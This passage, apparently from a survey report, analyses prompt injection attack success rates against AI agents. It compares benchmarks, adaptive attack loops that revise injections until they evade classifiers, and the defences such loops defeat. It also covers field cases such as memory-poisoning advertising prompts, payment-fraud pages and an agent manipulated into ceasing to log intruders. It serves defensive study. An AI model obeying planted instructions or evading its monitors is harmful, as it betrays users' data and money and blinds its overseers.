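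The success rate depended far more on the attacker's goal than on which judge scored the run. Three of the 35 goals only required the agent to output a particular phrase, and the language-model judge counted 35.7% of those runs as successful. The other 32 goals required an action such as sending an email, and only 2.5% of those runs succeeded. The phrase goals made up less than 9% of the runs but more than half of the full successes. If half of the runs had used phrase goals, the overall success rate would have been about 19%.

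The total is low partly because most of the rewordings made the attack less effective. By the rule-based judge's count, the unaltered wording succeeded in 5.5% of plain-text runs, the best of the 12 rewordings in 16.6% and the worst in 0.2%. Eight rewordings did worse than the unaltered wording in both formats. An attacker who had seen these results would use only the most effective wording, which succeeded more often than the average over all 13.

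### Current models under a security company's attacks

A version of DeepSeek V4 Flash did much worse in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, where attacks against it succeeded 49.5% of the time. PromptArmor, a security company, collects information about real attacks and builds them into tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. For example, an agent might encounter hostile content while analysing a bond portfolio. The attackers' goals include data theft and ransomware. All models run at medium effort, a setting that limits how much they reason.

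FrontierBreach covers much newer models than the academic studies. Four of them also have published results on attacks from Gray Swan's competitions.

| Model | FrontierBreach | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 | 2.3% (public tracker) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 | 8.5% (OpenAI, with safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 | 2.0% (Anthropic) |
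| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 | 20.0% (Anthropic), 27.0% (OpenAI) |

For Astra and Argon, the two sets of attacks give similar results. For Opus 5, the FrontierBreach rate is five times as high as the rate on the other set, and also exceeds the 3.7% that Anthropic measured in the browser without safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 probably also has a higher rate on FrontierBreach than on the other set, because its FrontierBreach rate is 10.0%, while The Decoder reports 2.8% for its predecessor, Fable 5, on Gray Swan's attacks. Opus 5 also looks slightly more vulnerable than Astra in FrontierBreach, but the margins of error overlap.

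Because every model faces the same benchmark, the leaderboard also shows how much the attack success rate can change between versions. The rate fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7, and from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for Astra, but only from 39.0% for GLM-5.2 to 37.1% for GLM-5.3. A study of an older model may therefore greatly overstate the current risk or describe it quite well, depending on the developer.

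PromptArmor has a commercial interest in high attack success rates (ASR) because they create demand for security products. It advertises "leading ASR on frontier models from every provider", presenting a high rate as a mark of quality. A company that competes on this measure has reason to keep the attacks that work and drop the others. That doesn't make the successes false, but it means the rates describe effective attacks rather than typical ones.

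It is also unclear what the leaderboard counts as one trial. Every rate on it equals a whole number out of 210 (Astra's 7.6%, for example, is 16 out of 210), so PromptArmor apparently counted 210 trials per model. A note gives "k=5", which could mean 42 scenarios with five runs each. In that case, runs of the same scenario are not independent, and the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones. It could also mean 210 scenarios, with an attack counted as successful if at least one of five tries worked. The rate for Opus 5 would then be about 2% per try if all scenarios were equally hard.

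The same correction would turn DeepSeek V4 Flash's 49.5% into about 13% per try, still five times the 2.5% that Ying and colleagues found for attacks requiring an action. The way successes are counted therefore cannot explain the whole difference between the two studies. The attacks and tasks also differed, and the harness may have too, but the published results aren't enough to separate their effects.

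### Comparing the set-ups with developers' tests

| Study | Models and release | Test date | Harness | Safeguards | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (StakeBench) | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mid-2025 | By June 2026 | NanoBrowser, BrowserUse | None added | Completed harmful action |
| Zhao and colleagues (*LivePI*) | Five models, early 2026 | Spring 2026 | OpenClaw | None in the main test | Attacker's goal reached under the influence of the text |
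| Wang, Tu and colleagues | Four models, September 2025 to early 2026 | First half of 2026 | OpenClaw | None in the main test | Harmful action without asking for confirmation |
| Ying and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2026 | August 2026 or later | DeepSeek Harness | None added | Simulated action with the right details, or the planted phrase as the answer |
| PromptArmor (FrontierBreach) | 22 models, 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Not stated with the leaderboard | Not stated with the leaderboard | Automatic check of the attacker's goal |

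StakeBench and *LivePI* count every run separately, as Anthropic does for its attempt-level rates, so the number of attempts allowed does not explain why both report higher rates than Anthropic. Counting by scenario, with many attempts at each, would have made the independent rates even higher.

The effect of the harness is well established. Wang and colleagues changed the browser agent while keeping the model and attacks the same, and Zhao and colleagues traced the failures in group chats to particular lines of code. There is also good evidence that the attacker's goal matters, because agents that readily followed a fake recommendation or repeated a phrase usually refused to leak data or move money.

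Model age is a less certain explanation for StakeBench's results. GPT-5 was about ten months old when the paper appeared, and FrontierBreach shows that newer models can be far more robust, but Wang and colleagues did not test a newer model in their shop. An up-to-date model also doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate. Zhao and colleagues tested models only a few months after release and still found overall rates of 10.7% to 29.6%.

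Safeguards could plausibly explain the difference in success rates, but these experiments don't settle whether they do. StakeBench and the two OpenClaw studies used third-party harnesses, which lack the auto mode that Anthropic builds into Claude Cowork. Zhao and colleagues tested their own defence, which screened incoming text and checked each tool request before it ran. It reduced the attack success rate for GPT-5.3-Codex from 27.2% to zero and interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls in ordinary tasks. But they wrote its rules with their own attacks in mind, and they counted an attack as stopped if the defence asked a human to approve the action, even though a distracted user might approve it.

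Many of the models with high attack success rates in independent tests have no developer's figure for comparison. VentureBeat's 2026 table lists no published injection test from Google for its Gemini 3 models, and only one from OpenAI for GPT-5.5, which used known attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall rate in *LivePI*, but a comparison of that rate with Anthropic's figures for Claude would reflect differences between the models as well as between the tests.

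Both Anthropic and independent researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, which allows a closer comparison. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, single attempts succeeded between 0% and 17.8% of the time, depending on the surface. The model's overall rate in *LivePI* and its 0.7% rate for email, documents and web tutorials both fall within that range, although the attackers and harnesses were different.

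## Experiments in which the attacker adapts

Several research groups have let attackers repeatedly revise failed attacks and retry them against the same agent. Attacks that rarely succeeded as first written often succeeded more than half the time after revision. These experiments produce some of the highest attack success rates in the field, but they also give the attacker more tries and more information than most other tests.

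### How an adaptive attack works

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive attack as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes some texts, scores the target's response to each, selects the most promising texts, and updates the approach before proposing more. A person can do this by trial and error. In a search program, one language model rewrites earlier texts and another scores the results. Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model to produce more texts like those that scored well.

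The score helps most when it shows more than success or failure. In the garden-centre example, the agent has to notice the planted sentence, treat it as part of its task, choose the calendar tool and enter the right date. Suppose each draft has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs 10,000 drafts on average, while one who can see which steps worked, and can work on the steps one at a time, needs about 40.

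A defence can reduce the success rate of known attacks to near zero and still fail against an attacker who adapts. When a developer trains a model on a list of attacks, or tunes a filter to catch them, the system changes how it handles those attacks and similar ones. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that the defence misses, and needs only one per scenario. The success rate of known attacks gives little idea of how long that search will take.

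Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that security researchers mean an attacker who refines attacks by interacting with the target, while machine-learning researchers often mean one who knows how the defence works. An attacker can fit either definition or both.

### New attacks on an existing benchmark

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an early experiment in which attackers adapted to an agent. The experiment used the AgentDojo benchmark to test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted the benchmark's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, and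 the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time.

The red-teamers developed their attacks on a random sample of user tasks from one simulated workplace and tested them on other tasks from the same workplace. The rise from 11% to 81% therefore doesn't come from tailoring an attack to one task. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which simulate travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack.

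The upgraded Sonnet was much more robust than its predecessor against the older attacks. A developer who compared the two versions only on those attacks would have measured a real improvement but missed how easily a new attack could defeat the upgraded model.

CAISI also measured the effect of repeating attacks without revising them. It took five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's largest files, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% because the model's output varies from run to run. Some attacks, however, must have failed almost every time.

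The 57% average also combined very different risks. Attempts to make the agent run a malicious script often succeeded and could open the user's computer to further attacks. Attempts at large-scale data theft succeeded less often but would do great damage if they worked.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, such as 2% for MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for two other defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, when they used AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

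Eight of the 12 defences protect agents on AgentDojo. The table gives the success rates of the researchers' search program.

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside content | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
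| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to detect injections | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The other four defences did no better, but the researchers tested them without agent tools. Attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, which both protect against jailbreaks. Attacks also succeeded in 100% of cases against StruQ and Data Sentinel, which protect against prompt injection.

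The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants defeated all 40 challenges. When the researchers compared both methods on a subset of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in 100%. Hundreds of people could attempt each scenario, so this result doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program.

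Part of the jump from 1% to 95% arises because AgentDojo normally gives each fixed attack one attempt, while the search program could try many texts in one scenario and needed only one success. The program also received the detectors' verdicts and confidence scores, which the operator of a commercial product could hide. The experiments mostly tested research defences on models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how Anthropic's auto mode would perform. Still, the results are a reason to find out whether Anthropic's red-teamers could revise their attacks with auto mode switched on.

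### Browser agents under revised attacks

*BrowseSafe++* includes an adaptive test of newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers work at Perplexity, which has its own browser agent, and at Purdue and Rutgers universities. They tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks each, with up to 64 attempts per task. Most of the original injections came from live websites.

The program first tries the original injection in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the web page and the user's files, messages and tools. If the attack fails, an automatic check identifies which parts of the attacker's goal the agent didn't carry out. A critic model reviews the agent's actions and suggests why the attack failed. Another model uses this feedback to revise the injection. The program can change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. It resets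 the sandbox before the next attempt.

The program keeps an archive of attempts, grouped by strategy and by the part of the goal that failed, so that it doesn't keep rewording one idea. It favours groups that have made progress or rarely been tried, and sometimes returns to the original injection and the best attempts so far.

| Agent | Original injection | After up to 64 attempts | Goals that change files, messages or settings | Goals that only change the answer |
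|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

The original injections would have given a misleading ranking of the models. They succeeded about four times as often against Sonnet 5 as against GPT-5.5, but after revision they succeeded less than half as often against Sonnet 5 as against GPT-5.5. Kimi K2 looked almost as safe as GPT-5.5 at first but had the highest attack success rate after revision.

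The first column counts one attempt and the second up to 64, so repetition alone could explain some of the increase. The researchers did not publish a comparison in which the program repeats the original injection 64 times, but the formula for repeated attempts gives a rough ceiling. At the original success rates, repetition should break at most about 27% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 31% with Kimi K2. The observed rates of 65% and 95% are far higher, so revising the injection must have made a large difference. For Sonnet 5, the ceiling is about 73%, well above the observed 31%, so the calculation can't separate the effects of repetition and revision.

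The attacker's goal matters as much as the choice of model. The percentages imply that the goal in 700 of the 1,024 tasks was only to change the agent's answer, while in 291 it was to change the application's state, for example by sending a message or altering a file. The overall rates therefore mostly reflect changed answers. Against Sonnet 5, attacks changed the application's state in 23 of the 291 tasks, or 7.90%. That rate is more relevant than the overall 30.66% to a company worried about stolen data or deleted files, although a wrong answer can also do harm if the user acts on it.

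The results for changed state are also easier to interpret than those for changed answers. A program could check whether a file or message had changed, while a language model had to judge the answers. Each planted passage had to contain an instruction but could also contain false facts, so some of the changed answers may reflect ordinary misinformation, as with the fake reviews in the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues.

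The program succeeded against all seven agents in 284 tasks and against Sonnet 5 in about 314, so nine in ten of Sonnet 5's failures came on tasks where every other agent failed too. Presumably these tasks had goals that were easy to reach or hard to distinguish from what the user wanted.

The researchers also trained a detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, and placed it in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

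| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on the first attempt | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| User tasks completed when there is no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections. But the attacker could revise a blocked text like any other, and nearly all the successful attacks eventually got past the detector. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed the application's state, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed the attack.

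### Training on an attacker's successes

Developers also use adaptive attackers to train their models. Nasr and colleagues point to research on image classifiers, where training on attacks prepared in advance gave little protection against new ones. Training worked better when an attacker kept producing new attacks as the model changed, but only against the kinds of attack the attacker used. OpenAI's self-play with GPT-Red uses this better method, but it remains unclear how many kinds of attack GPT-Red covers.

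He and colleagues ran the retraining experiment in which PISmith's larger collection of successful attacks often gave a weaker defence than RL-Hammer's. They used two small models and two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy correct actions, while in reinforcement learning it earns rewards for producing correct actions itself. They then attacked each retrained model with one fixed attack method and two adaptive search programs not used in training. The table shows how many of the 40 test tasks the most successful of the three methods broke. The last column is for attacks from the researchers' own tool, PIPETTE.

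| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. With only 40 tasks, differences of one or two tasks could easily be chance. On Llama, PISmith had collected 1,783 attacks and RL-Hammer 1,671, so those two cases hardly test the effect of a larger collection. On Qwen, where PISmith's collection was much larger, the two training methods gave opposite results.

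PIPETTE produced the largest collection for each model and the best defence in all four cases, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. PIPETTE gives its attacking model an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new strategy instead of new wording. To identify strategies, a language model describes how each attack works, and the program builds a dictionary of the ones that recur. The researchers then scored how well each tool's dictionary explained attacks from an outside source, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

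Variety is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't prove it. The collections also differed in size and sampling, and the researchers used a similar score to reward PIPETTE during its search. According to Help Net Security, the researchers have not compared the score with human judgement.

If the explanation is right, testing a model with the attacker used to train it can understate the attack success rate, even in new scenarios, because the attacker will probably reuse strategies the model has learned to resist. OpenAI's 0.21% success rate for indirect attacks on GPT-6 Astra is therefore weaker evidence of general robustness than the same rate would be from an attacker not used in training.

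Testing with a different adaptive attacker helps, but the success rate still depends on which attacker is used. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, one of the two search programs broke 50% of the tasks and the other 92.5%. After training with the full PIPETTE method, the rates fell to 5% and 10%. Neither program was given information about how PIPETTE works, and an attacker with that knowledge might do better, as the MELON results suggest.

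Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues broke the MetaSecAlign defence in 96% of cases, while those by He and colleagues broke it in at most 12.5%. He and colleagues used a small attacking model and tested the defence on Llama-3.1-8B. Even without the defence, their strongest search program hijacked that model in only 17.5% of tasks. A low success rate in an adaptive test can therefore reflect a weak attacker, or a target model not capable enough to carry out the attacker's task.

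### Attacks spread over a conversation

An attacker who talks directly to a model can adapt within a single conversation. SC Media reports that Cisco compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI.

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
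| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Cisco calls these attacks prompt injection, but the study appears to test chat models rather than agents. SC Media describes conversations with base models and mentions no tools. Most of the attacks are also closer to jailbreaks. The harmful content includes hate speech and specialised advice, and the methods include role-play and splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts.

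The conversations averaged about five messages, so the attacker had several chances to get a harmful answer. That may explain part of the increase, but not the results for three Amazon models, which resisted attacks better in conversations than in single messages. The sample was also fairly small, at about 97 conversations per model.

*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of agents that make payments, gives different results because it counts only unauthorized transfers that the agent actually carries out. At difficulty levels 2 to 4, single messages caused 10 transfers in about 36,600 tests, while conversations caused 130 in about 34,900. One technique, which involves a forged receipt, accounted for 112 of the 130. Without that technique, single messages caused 9 transfers and conversations caused 18. An average increase for conversations can therefore depend almost entirely on one technique.

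Neither study shows how much an attacker would gain by revising a hostile web page. Both are more relevant to agents that negotiate with strangers or answer customers, because an attacker there can read the agent's reply and try again.

### Do real attackers get this much feedback?

Cisco defends its conversation tests by arguing that "real adversaries iterate", but Anthropic considers its own adaptive tests more permissive than real conditions. Both can be right, since a real attacker may try repeatedly but learn little from each failure. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page may be able to see that it worked, for example because a message arrives, but usually sees nothing when an agent ignores it, and so has no clue about what to change.

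The attackers in these experiments could learn much more than an ordinary website owner can about a visitor's agent. The attacking program in *BrowseSafe++* could use the agent's answers, its actions and a list of unmet conditions, and it could attack the same task 64 times. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked.

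But an attacker can get similar feedback by practising on a copy of the agent, as GPT-Red did before it attacked the office vending machine. The objection depends on how well attacks transfer from the copy to the victim. CAISI's attacks worked on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar environments, so hiding the user's exact task may offer little protection. However, all of those tests used the same model and testing software, so they don't show how well an attack would work in a different harness or against unknown safeguards.

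Limiting attempts doesn't always help much either. Attacks on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 79% of tasks within eight attempts, nearly three times the highest rate that could be expected from repeating the original injection. The detector raised the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, counting 64 for each task in which no attack succeeded. That is a modest increase for an attacker who can practise in private, but it could matter more if every failed attempt risked detection.

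Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how many resources that would take. Their 95% success rates are therefore not forecasts of how often ordinary users will suffer an attack. The researchers also accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

The original injections in *BrowseSafe++*, which succeeded in at most 4% of tasks, are closer to what an opportunistic attacker might use. The rates at which adapted injections caused changes of state are a better guide to the threat from an attacker who can practise on the same agent and wants it to take a harmful action.

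Even the low rates may understate the danger of ordinary hostile pages. The researchers collected live injections with a classifier and a list of suspicious phrases, then kept only those that other language models also recognised as attacks. The benchmark therefore excludes injections subtle enough to escape these checks, which may be the ones agents are most likely to follow.

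## Evidence from products in use

Researchers choose the agent's permissions, safeguards and attackers in a laboratory test, whereas in a product in use, customers grant the permissions, the developer supplies the safeguards, and attackers have their own aims. Observing such products can reveal threats that no tester thought of, but it usually can't establish an attack success rate. That calculation requires knowing how many agents read hostile text and ignored it, as well as how many were hijacked, and failed attacks rarely leave a trace that anyone looks for.

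### How people run a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked the user to approve risky steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the checks. Counting an attack as stopped once the agent asks for approval therefore relies on users checking requests more carefully than many do.

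Anthropic measured that attention by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one approval request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study measured. They refused the command in 13.6% of sessions, and in only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. Auto mode, the set of safeguards described earlier, blocked 89% of the same commands.

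Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. The comparison could also mislead if the systems flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. The figures cover the agent's own mistakes as well as any attacks.

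### The commissioned test of Claude Code

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection attacks on Claude Code and OpenAI's rival product, Codex, in the versions available on July 17, 2026. Trajectory Labs used 72 indirect injection scenarios that it withheld from Anthropic, and ran each ten times per model and setting. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

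| Product and setting | Model | Attack success rate | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.00% for each | 0 of 720 for each |
| Claude Code, no permission checks | Average of Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% | About 2 of 2,160, if it covers the same three models |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

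As the second row shows, auto mode had only about two successful attacks to prevent, so the test could show little about what it adds. The models resisted almost every attack without it, whereas in Anthropic's browser test, most of the protection for some models came from the safeguards. Codex's Auto-review had more successful attacks to prevent, and cut their number by about 70%.

Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them on the models in the table. The attacks therefore weren't tailored to any of those models, and GPT-5.6 Sol had no obvious disadvantage. Anthropic doesn't say whether Trajectory Labs revised any of the attacks with auto mode switched on.

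Both agents also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. Anthropic advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying model. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figures may already have been out of date.

In a smaller but harder test of the classifier, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response, and the classifier then missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%, counting both those that Apollo shared and a second set that it withheld. Anthropic cautions that Apollo designed these attacks to find failures, so 7% isn't the miss rate in real traffic.

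The day after Anthropic published its results, the software developer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval but doubted that it could stop every kind of attack.

### Why a later success doesn't contradict the zero

A few weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger's attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, in samples of five, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

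Anthropic told him that the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic had also acknowledged in its August article that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommended that users review high-stakes changes themselves. But it had made auto mode the default for many customers, who may reasonably have taken the published figure of zero as a stronger assurance.

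The two results are compatible because the commissioned test measured how often a sample of attacks succeeded, while Rehberger looked for one attack that works. The test recorded no successes, so the success rate of similar attacks is likely to be at most about 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, or 4% if only the 72 scenarios were. Rehberger's attack proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how common such attacks are.

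Suppose that one in every thousand possible attack designs works 70% of the time and the rest never work. A test of 72 designs chosen at random would have a 93% chance of including no working design, and the average success rate over all designs would be 0.07%. A researcher who found a working design would measure a success rate of about 70% for it. An attacker who found it would care about that rate rather than the average, because he could use that design alone.

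Rehberger's percentages are imprecise because they come from so few runs. The 95% Wilson interval is 23% to 88% for three successes in five runs, and 38% to 96% for four in five. He described his results as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. He argued that protection should come from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and controlling its network connections. Those measures limit the damage from a successful injection, but the model's attack success rate wouldn't reflect that.

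### Hostile instructions on public web pages

To find out what real attackers attempt, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers first looked for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They then used Gemini to judge whether each passage was a real injection or part of an article about prompt injection, and people reviewed the results.

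Most of the injections Google reported in April 2026 were crude. Some site owners had planted pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others wanted assistants to add useful context to a summary, promote their business or stay away from the site. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make the agent delete the user's files. Google published an example of a file-deletion injection but considered it unlikely to succeed. It found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

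Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without absolute numbers, this could be a rise from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also vary in size, so if Google compared raw counts, part of the increase could come from a larger archive.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), an academic study of the same archive, does report how many web addresses it covered. It analysed 1.2 billion from October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. At that rate, an agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would reach a page with an injection roughly every four months. Real agents don't browse at random, though, and an attacker can place text where particular agents are likely to go.

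Site operators had planted 80.6% of these injections on their own sites, often to control or detect automated visitors. Only 1.8% came from users posting comments or similar material, although several of the experiments described earlier, including the one with hostile shop reviews, used this channel. Many of the texts were copies. In a larger collection that also drew on two search engines for internet-connected devices, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, and the most common was an instruction to output random numbers.

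Khodayari and colleagues then tested the injections in 5,200 trials by asking 13 models to summarize a page. Models complied in at most 8% of trials, with the highest rate among smaller models reading plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are close to those for unrevised live injections in *BrowseSafe++*, which is further evidence that most hostile text on the web today is much weaker than what a determined attacker could write.

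Like the collection behind *BrowseSafe++*, both scans probably miss the subtlest attacks, because they began with lists of known phrases. Common Crawl also omits most social media and contains no private email. The finding of low sophistication therefore applies to public pages with recognisable injections, and targeted attacks could look quite different.

### Advertising through the user's own prompt

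Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts meant to plant promotional instructions in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in fields such as finance, health and law. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products.

The links were typically behind a button that offered to summarise a page. Clicking the button opened the assistant with a prefilled request that asked for the summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant therefore received the hostile text as if the user had written it. This is direct injection as Wang and colleagues use the term, and it was the type that succeeded most often in their shopping experiment.

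The attempts required little skill. Microsoft traced them to freely available tools that their makers promote as a way to gain visibility in AI answers, and compared installing one to adding a plugin to a website.

Microsoft did not measure how often the prompts worked. It said their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. It gave its customers search queries for finding users who had clicked such links, but published no totals for links, clicks or altered memories. The 50 prompts show that the practice exists across many industries, but the number of affected users could be a few hundred or millions.

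Developers mostly test for stolen data, deleted files and unwanted payments, while many of the attempts that Google and Microsoft found had a commercial aim. In the shopping experiment, GPT-5 usually bought the promoted product but almost never posted private data. A product can therefore have a very low attack success rate in its system card and still be open to a kind of manipulation that companies already attempt.

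### Fraud, infected tools and a flaw in Copilot

Security companies have also reported attempts to steal money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a page found by Forcepoint containing a fully specified PayPal payment for an agent to carry out. Mascellino's (2026) *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that Zscaler found websites trying to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

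In October, Barracuda described phishing emails that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Hidden text in the emails was meant to make the assistant present them as legitimate or urgent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. All three companies sell protection against such threats.

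Percentages in such reports can be mistaken for attack success rates. Ox Security examined 542,207 software components, including MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 22% of the MCP servers that Ox Security had flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, in which a tool carries hostile instructions for the agent. That percentage covers only servers that already looked suspicious, so it doesn't show what share of all MCP servers are dangerous. It also doesn't measure how likely an agent is to obey one.

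Some injections have worked against deployed products. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025, could expose a company's internal data to an outsider. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, François Deruty of the security company Sekoia says that defences have since adapted but that the principle behind the flaw remains valid.

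In the same article, Adrien Merveille of Check Point describes a successful attack on an unnamed company that used AI agents to search its security logs for intruders. Attackers planted an instruction in the data that the agents read, and an agent stopped recording the attackers' activity. If his account is accurate, an injection can disable the system that would have reported it, so the number of known successes may be lower than the actual number.

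### The AI Risk Quadrant

The AI Risk Quadrant, published in June 2026, assesses products by examining their design instead of waiting for attacks. It scores 100 agents in ten classes, from coding tools to customer-service systems. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) calls it the first independent rating of its kind, but Adversa AI is a security company.

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) found that only 11% of the agents reviewed combined broad capabilities with strong defences, while 40% had broad capabilities and weak defences. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports that 98% of the agents had what the reviewers call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out.

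The review measures conditions and controls, not attack success. As Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains, reviewers score each agent's documented default configuration, using published research, vendor documentation and inferences from its architecture. They rate its attack surface A (how exposed it is) and its blast radius B (how much damage it could do) from 1 to 10, and its defences D from 0 to 15. The overall score is

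B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5).

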